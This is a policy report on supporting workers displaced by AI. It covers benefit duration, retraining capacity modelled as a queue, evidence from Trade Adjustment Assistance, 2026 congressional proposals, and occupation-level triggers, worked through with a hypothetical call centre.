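American evidence from the Great Recession suggests that longer benefits did little to make people put off taking a job, which is the usual objection to them. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) draws on studies which found that longer benefits had little effect on how many people found work but kept more unemployed people looking. Among those unemployed for at least 26 weeks, 9.3 per cent left the labour force each month. Ten more weeks of benefits lowered that rate by about half a percentage point.

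Jobs were scarce in those years, so longer benefits might delay people's return to work more when vacancies are plentiful. But the damage from Chinese imports lasted because people left the labour force, so even a modest reduction in the number who leave is valuable. A planner can limit the risk of delay by lengthening benefits only while people from the occupation struggle to find work.

### When too many people need retraining at once

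Levy Yeyati, an economist at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires and the Inter-American Development Bank, models retraining as a queue. Teachers, course places and advisers are limited, so if AI displaces people faster than training can absorb them, everyone waits longer. Some give up and leave the labour force, for example by claiming disability benefits or retiring early. The number of people who complete the move to new work each year is

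M = Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

Here U is the number of people waiting or training, Z is the most people the system can handle in a year, and ρ is the rate at which people would get through if there were no queue. Levy Yeyati sets ρ at 1.26 a year from records of federal training, so the average person would need about nine and a half months without a queue. In his main scenario, Z is 2.6 per cent of the workforce a year. The formula implies that people would take about a year on average to get through if U holds steady at 1 per cent of the workforce, and about 25 months at 5 per cent.

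Levy Yeyati compares two paths on which AI eventually takes over the same 35 per cent of work. Adoption goes from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level in 14.6 years on the slower path and in 4.4 years on the faster one. He set the model so that 8 per cent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good on the slower path, to match a survey of displaced workers. On the faster path, the model predicts that 26 per cent leave for good.

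Training places therefore benefit others in the queue as well as the people who fill them. At the peak of the slower transition, each additional displaced worker costs the others in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. Doubling training capacity reduces that cost to 0.31 years.

The model's capacity is an assumption that covers every route into new work, including ordinary hiring. It equals about 4.5 million Americans a year. Far fewer people receive formal training. In the 2024 programme year, 37,119 displaced workers received training under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal training law. If the example occupation of 100,000 laid off 10,600 people at once and they all wanted training, they would need more than a quarter of those places.

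*Labor, Despite AI*, a July 2026 presentation by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, is much more hopeful. In their model, AI must learn from data that workers generate, and unemployed people can retrain in skills that AI can't automate. The researchers simulate 20 years in which AI's running costs fall by 90 per cent or the automatable share of new workers' skills rises ninefold. Long-run unemployment stays below 6.5 per cent, largely because the share of unemployed people who retrain rises from 17 per cent to as much as 69 per cent.

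The result depends on people and AI continuing to produce more together than separately. If AI becomes a perfect substitute for workers' other skills and can also do far more of the tasks they can do, unemployment reaches 15 per cent even though 62 per cent of the unemployed retrain.

The two models differ most in their assumptions about training. In *Labor, Despite AI*, the cost of retraining doesn't depend on how many other people want it, so there is never a queue. Levy Yeyati's model includes a queue, which is closer to how colleges work in the short run, though they can add places over several years. The favourable wage evidence in *Labor, Despite AI* comes mainly from firms that adopted AI in 2021 and 2022, before chatbots spread. After adoption, pay for workers in exposed jobs grew 2 to 3 per cent more than their colleagues' pay, but at firms that were cutting staff it fell behind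 by roughly 6 to 7 per cent. A planner should therefore count the available training places before relying on the more optimistic model.

### What American retraining has achieved

Trade Adjustment Assistance paid for workers' training and their living costs while they trained. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) reviews six decades of evidence on the programme. The most widely cited evaluation, by the research firm Mathematica in 2012, found that after four years participants' employment and earnings had almost caught up with those of similar people who had also been unemployed. But participants had lost so much income while training that the programme cost society a net $53,802 per participant.

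Benjamin Hyman, one of the wage insurance researchers, reached the opposite conclusion in 2018. Some government investigators approved far more petitions than others in the same industry, so whether workers got help depended partly on which investigator handled their case. He compared these workers using 20 years of data and found that participants gave up about $10,000 while training but earned $50,000 more over ten years. The gains lasted only in states with longer courses.

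Hyman's result is more convincing than Mathematica's because who got help depended more on chance. Mathematica also stopped its study after four years, in the middle of the Great Recession, when many participants had only just finished their courses. Two or three years will probably also be too soon to judge an AI training scheme.

Training isn't clearly better than wage insurance for everyone. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) uses records from Virginia and finds that the two may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. A worker who can start another job now could take wage insurance and leave the training place to someone who can't.

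The programme's biggest failure was reaching so few people. Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million jobs, but the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year in 2004–2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Officials approved no applications in the programme's first six years, from 1962. Approval rates also changed with politics, falling from 81 per cent in 1980 to below 15 per cent in the next two years.

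Much of this happened because workers had to prove that trade had caused their job loss. Proving that AI was the cause would be harder still, since even economists with access to payroll records can't fully separate its effect on hiring from other causes. Leibenluft therefore argues that most help should be available to all displaced workers, whatever the cause, with additional support for those whose occupations have changed most. He adds that it would be perverse to give a well-paid worker who lost a job to AI far more than a low-paid worker who lost one for another reason.

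### What politicians and researchers proposed in 2026

CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes a series of new bills in Congress, many of them centred on training. None has become law. The main proposals are:

- **Longer benefits.** Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of workers. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 per cent, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*.
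- **A fund paid for by the AI industry.** Senator Mark Kelly's bill would support training and paid work that leads to a qualification, as supporters explain in Senator Mark Kelly's office's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026).
- **Public jobs.** Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax AI tokens and spend the money on work in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment, as reported by Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.
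- **Benefits run by unions.** Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, would have unions run both jobless benefits and retraining, which would also help them to recruit members.
- **An automation insurance fund.** Chequer and colleagues calculate that a tax of 0.74 per cent on profits and data sales could pay about $120,000 to workers who can show that their employer fully automated their job. They assume that only a tenth of those affected could show this.

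Some help for workers doesn't need Congress. RAISE US, a non-profit set up in June by a former Democratic commerce secretary and a former Republican governor, has over $500 million for education and training. It is starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

These proposals differ on whether help should be specific to AI. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues against this. If Congress had created wage or training subsidies for radiologists, whose jobs once seemed at risk, it would have spent the money on people who turned out not to need it. The magazine prefers improving unemployment insurance, which works for any shock. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) favours targeted policies that adapt, because AI will affect some workers much more than others.

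Eligibility for benefits should not depend on whether AI caused the job loss, because workers can't prove the cause and officials would spend months checking. But whoever decides which courses to fund, and where, needs to know which occupations are shrinking.

Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues for helping workers now despite uncertainty about AI. The argument is persuasive for measures that cost little when few people lose their jobs, but less so for a subsidy whose value depends on the right diagnosis of the problem.

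### How long support should last

Most existing support is much shorter than the time pay would take to adjust.

| | Length |
|---|---|
| Regular unemployment benefits | Up to 26 weeks in most states |
| Benefits under the Wyden bill, with unemployment at 8.5% | 52 weeks |
| Wage insurance for trade-displaced workers (closed) | 2 years |
| Benefits during training for trade-displaced workers (closed) | Up to 3 years |
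| Pay freeze that lowers relative pay by 10%, at 3.1% wage growth | 3.5 years |
| Pay freeze that lowers relative pay by 20%, at 3.1% wage growth | 7.3 years |

The adjustment time shows how long employers may go on hiring fewer people than they would at a lower wage, so it is a guide to how long the programme should stay open. It doesn't mean that each worker needs seven years of benefits, because how long each person needs help depends on how quickly people find other work. A translator who loses a job in the sixth year should get as much help as one who loses it in the first.

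A simple formula can set the length of benefits. If a share f of jobseekers finds work each month, the number of months until only a share s is still looking is

months = ln(s) / ln(1 − f)

When 15 per cent of unemployed workers find work each month, 38 per cent are still looking after 26 weeks. If AI lowers the monthly rate to 10 per cent, 53 per cent are still looking after that time. To keep the share who run out of benefits at 38 per cent, benefits would have to last about 40 weeks, or about 82 weeks if only 5 per cent found work each month. These figures assume that people's chances of finding work don't get worse the longer they search. In practice they often do, so benefits would probably have to last longer than this.

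A trigger based on general unemployment would miss a problem in one occupation. If all 10,600 missing workers in the earlier example were unemployed, they would raise the national rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The rate was 4 per cent in November, so they would not get the Wyden bill's 52 weeks of benefits.

### Signals for extending, changing or ending support

Planners can instead track four signals for the occupation itself. No study provides tested thresholds, so the thresholds below are starting points to adjust using the occupation's own history.

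| Signal | How to measure it | Extend or add support | Reduce or change support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-finding rate | Share of the occupation's jobseekers who start work each month, compared with similar jobseekers from less exposed occupations | More than 20% below its usual relation to theirs: lengthen benefits | Back within 10%: return to the normal length |
| Posted pay | Advertised pay for the same job title at the same workplace, compared with general wage growth | Relative pay holds while hiring is weak: consider a hiring subsidy | Relative pay has fallen by the required amount: end the subsidy |
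| Pay freezes | Share of job-stayers with unchanged base pay, compared with less exposed occupations | At least 10 points higher: look for other signs of a binding floor | No higher for a year: check the diagnosis again |
| Vacancies elsewhere | Vacancies per jobseeker in jobs that people could enter after a year's training and that pay at least 80% of their old wage | Fewer than one for every two jobseekers: fund longer courses for a wider range of work | More than one each: spend more on job-search help and wage insurance |

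The comparisons with less exposed occupations matter because a recession would lower everyone's job-finding rate. That would be a good reason to lengthen benefits for all unemployed workers, but not to create a special programme for translators.

Pay freezes are the least reliable of the four signals, because standard annual raises can keep relative pay rigid even when no pay is frozen. Planners should never start or end support based on freezes alone.

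A trigger should take effect only when its threshold has been crossed for two quarters in a row, so that one unusual quarter doesn't change anyone's benefits. The gap between the 20 and 10 per cent thresholds has the same purpose. People who have started a course should keep their funding until they finish, even if the signals change. Writing the triggers into the programme's rules would protect it from sudden changes like the collapse in approvals after 1980.

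Job adverts show changes within weeks. Hyman and colleagues followed displaced workers using the quarterly earnings records that states collect from employers for unemployment insurance. These records usually don't list occupations, so a planner would have to match them to benefit claims. They also don't include people who have never had a job. To count missing entrants, the planner could ask local colleges how many of their recent graduates found work in the occupation they trained for.

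### A call-centre workforce under three diagnoses

Suppose a call centre in a small town employs 1,000 people at $18 an hour, and 40 per cent of them leave each year. AI has made their work less valuable, and the planner has to find out which of three things is happening.

**A binding wage floor.** The centre would keep all 1,000 workers if it could pay them $16.20, but it keeps both current and starting pay at $18. With a labour-demand elasticity of 1, it wants only 900 workers at that wage. Turnover is high enough that it can reach 900 by pausing hiring for about ten weeks. Nobody loses a job, but the centre hires nearly 100 fewer people than it otherwise would have. Its job adverts still offer $18, even though many qualified applicants would take less.

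A subsidy of $1.80 an hour for new hires makes sense here, and it could shrink to zero over three and a half years as wages elsewhere rise. Applicants need the most help, and many of them are looking for a first job, so the planner should advertise the programme through schools and colleges as well as the unemployment office.

If pay is flexible, the centre lowers its starting rate to $16.20 and keeps hiring. A hiring subsidy would mostly pay for jobs that the centre would fill anyway. Wage insurance and unemployment benefits don't help much either, because nobody has been displaced. Instead, newcomers earn about $3,700 a year less than they otherwise would. They would benefit from a tax credit for all low-paid workers and from evening courses that lead to better-paid work.

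An employee at a call centre handles six calls an hour, at a cost of $3 each. An AI system handles them for 50 cents each, including checks and the cost of mistakes. To compete, a person would have to work for $3 an hour, far below the legal minimum. By the end of the year, the centre plans to keep only 150 people, to handle difficult calls. If 300 leave on their own, it will have to lay off 550.

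Training capacity is now the main problem. Suppose 300 of the 550 want to retrain and the local college takes 120 people each year. The last 60 can't start for two years, but regular benefits run out after six months. The planner could pay the college to open more places before the layoffs begin, find places elsewhere, or ask the centre to spread the layoffs over a longer period. Offering wage insurance to staff of any age would also help. Someone who takes a full-time job at $15 an hour would get an extra $1.50 an hour under the old American formula, or $6,240 over two years. If 250 people did this, it would cost about $1.6 million and leave the training places for others.

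| Measure | Binding floor | Flexible pay | AI cheaper than any wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy for new hires | Yes, for about 3.5 years | No | No |
| Support for low-paid newcomers | Not because of AI | Yes | Not because of AI |
| Large increase in training places | No | No | Yes, before the layoffs |
| Benefits that lengthen when job-finding falls | Yes, few claims | Yes, few claims | Yes, many claims |
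| Wage insurance for anyone displaced | Yes, few claims | Yes, few claims | Yes, many claims |
| Job-search help that includes first-time jobseekers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A planner can set up the last three measures before knowing how AI is affecting pay at the call centre, because they are sound under every diagnosis. Benefits and wage insurance pay out only when someone has lost a job, so they cost little if there are no layoffs. Job-search help is cheap and useful whatever the reason for weak hiring.

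The planner should diagnose the problem before funding a hiring subsidy or new training places, and the diagnosis can change. Suppose the planner starts with a subsidy because the wage floor seems to bind. A year later, the call centre still pays $18 an hour and has plenty of applicants, but it advertises half as many jobs even with the subsidy. The planner should then check what an AI-handled call now costs. If a person could compete only by working for less than the minimum wage, the planner should stop subsidising new hires, honour the payments already promised, and spend the rest on training places while most of the staff still have jobs.
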